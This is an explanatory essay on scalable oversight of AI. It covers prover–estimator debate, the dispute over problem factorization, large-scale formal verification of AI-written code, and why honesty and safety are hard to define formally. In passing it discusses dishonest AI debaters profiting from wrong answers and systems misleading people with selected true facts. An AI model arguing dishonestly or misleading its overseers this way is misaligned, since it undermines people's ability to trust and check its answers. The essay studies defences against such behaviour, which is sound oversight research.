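Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write everything out. For a change to a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. With three more authors, they have since proposed prover–estimator debate, in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob. In slightly simplified form, the debate goes like this:

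1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the possible answers to the smaller questions.
4. A calculation compares these estimates with Bob's previous one. If they do not fit together, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the error and loses points for having got it wrong.
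5. Alice chooses one of the smaller questions, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When the question is small enough, a person answers it. Alice gains or loses points according to how far off Bob's last estimate was and whether she predicted the direction. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.

In the large-number example, Bob can run the test and say that the number is certainly not prime. When Alice lists ten ranges, he gives each a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent because they add up to 100 per cent and exactly one range contains the factor. Alice has to choose a range and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she chooses blindly and says that 10 per cent is too high, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob can defend the right answer without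 finding the factor.

The rules must also protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose her answer is right and depends on two true claims, but Bob gives it a 20 per cent chance of being right. If he rates both claims as very likely, the comparison in step 4 shows that his ratings are inconsistent. To stay consistent, he has to give at least one claim a chance of 60 per cent or less. Alice chooses that claim, a person confirms it, and she gains at least 0.4 points. Later rounds count for more, so she can make up for earlier losses.

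Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller question that might come up and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cause only a small error about the whole. More precisely, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, for some fairly small number ρ.

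For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if two of those eight are wrong. If exactly two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. One wrong step is enough to break a proof. If each of ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50 per cent, so ρ is 10.

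The difference greatly affects the number of debates needed for a useful training signal, which grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. An argument that splits ten ways in each of six rounds has a million smallest parts. It needs about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4, but a million if ρ is 10, which is no better than checking every part. So this answer to obfuscated arguments is least useful for long proofs, which are the source of the precedent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write their mathematical claims in Lean and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

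If an argument is unstable, the rules favour rejecting it even when it is right. This loses useful answers but is safer than accepting wrong ones. The paper proves that Bob has a strategy, using not much more computing power than a dishonest Alice does, that on average stops her from gaining from wrong answers, whether or not her argument is stable.

That guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody can run it, and the theorem does not establish whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows very fast with the number of parts in each split. Going from two parts to ten multiplies it by more than 80 million, so Alice would have to split questions into very few parts at a time.

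The theorem also assumes that the person at the end is right and that the smaller answers are combined by a fixed rule. In an everyday argument, somebody has to judge whether the parts support the whole, and they could make a mistake like Kempe's. The paper lists systematic errors by human judges among the problems that remain.

The paper's main theorem was also wrong in an earlier preprint, because of how the authors had defined stability. Three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake. In the July 2026 version, the authors thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

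There is less evidence on how well people would judge such debates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, most debate experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges. These experiments have shown some promise on standard datasets, but language models may miss different errors than people do.

### Whether the work can be divided at all

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope behind debate, which is that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the reasons for it lead back to something a person fully understood. This goal is demanding because it covers every such answer, including answers to questions that are hard to divide into smaller ones.

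Critics of this kind of division, which researchers call problem factorization, concede that it sometimes works well, as when an assembly line divides up the making of a car or a competitive market divides production among firms. But critics such as the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubt that most problems can be divided this way. Making AI safe involves many subproblems, each of which would have to be divided in turn, and a single one that cannot be divided may spoil the result. Critics also point out that large organisations are often bad at intellectual work, and they expect AI systems that imitate people to have similar trouble working together. Some are more hopeful about mathematics than about real-world problems, and if they are right, success with proofs is poor evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

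Defenders reply that organisations have problems, such as competition for promotion, that copies of a single AI system need not share. They can also point out that a hundred people should do at least as well as one, since they can let one of them do the whole job. But giving one person the whole job defeats the purpose of dividing the work, which was to make every judgment small enough for a person to trust.

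A better defence is that overseers mainly need to divide up the checking. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes uses the choice of a travel destination to compare amplification and debate. In amplification, copies of an AI system do the many small tasks involved. In debate, two systems each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal, so only the points in dispute need to be small enough to judge. Mathematicians usually work this way too. Hales and Ferguson planned the Kepler proof as a whole, and other people later checked it in parts.

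However, people often know things that they cannot justify in small steps. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that experts are often right to be 90 per cent confident in an answer even when they cannot write out an argument that a layperson could verify. Their confidence may rest on years of experience and on concepts the layperson lacks. An AI system that learned from a huge amount of data could be in the same position.

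Recent formal proofs, such as Anthropic's of Fermat's Last Theorem, are the defenders' best evidence, because AI agents produced them by working on small tasks. But Lean rejected every invalid piece, and advice on economic policy has no equivalent check. Even with Lean, Axiom's staff had to intervene when its agents' small proofs were not combining into a proof of the classification.

### Letting software check the steps

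Computer programs are an important exception, because software can check proofs about them too. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, tried this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) mentions a billion lines.

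The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Nobody could test that many inputs one by one. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

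The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the computer, with one type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of the Linux operating system. It also doesn't rule out other bugs. A program for opening photographs could satisfy it by producing a blank picture every time. Anthropic published the statements for some tests that Claude could not prove, which helps readers see the limits of the guarantee.

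Less than three weeks later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of more ambitious properties for Signal, a widely used encrypted messaging system. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that readers must trust, which state the properties and describe the processor. That is less than 0.5% of the total, but it would fill 650 pages at 40 lines a page.

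People who hear that software is "formally verified" can expect too much. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of its SP1 Hypercube system. After a bug turned up, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established some strong security properties for parts of the system. Keles proposes that developers stop calling software formally verified and always say which properties they have proved.

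### Why "honest" is harder to state than "does not crash"

Anthropic could take its statements from existing tests, and nearly everyone agrees that a program should not crash. Keles argues that correctness is harder to define in the parts of a system closest to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. There are general guidelines for a good seat but no formula. Honesty and safety are at least as hard to define as a good user interface.

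"A system that makes only true statements" is a poor definition of an honest system. A system that never says anything would qualify, as would one that misleads people with carefully chosen facts, while one that made an innocent mistake would not. Deciding what is true can also be difficult. *Debate update* gives the example "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king. The researchers therefore asked their judges which of two answers was better.

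Barnes and Christiano's goal is for AI systems to "honestly tell us everything they know", which they admit is vague. In their more definite version, a system that recommends a plan because it believes the plan will have certain consequences should tell people what those consequences are. Before a proof assistant could check this, someone would have to define when a neural network believes something and when it recommends a plan because of that belief. Researchers have not agreed on either definition.

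Safety raises a similar problem. Claude needed a model of a computer to prove that a program does not crash. To prove that a plan will not harm anyone, it would need a model of everyone the plan affects, and people would first have to agree on what counts as harm. If their definition left out a kind of harm that people care about, the kernel would still accept an AI system's proof that the plan is harmless under that definition.

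An AI system can still give machine-checked proofs of the mathematical claims in its argument and of some properties of its code, and leave the rest to human judges. Software can also track how the judges' answers fit together, as it did for the lemmas in the Fermat project. For a large set of judgments, it could list the questions nobody has answered and the answers copied from an earlier case.
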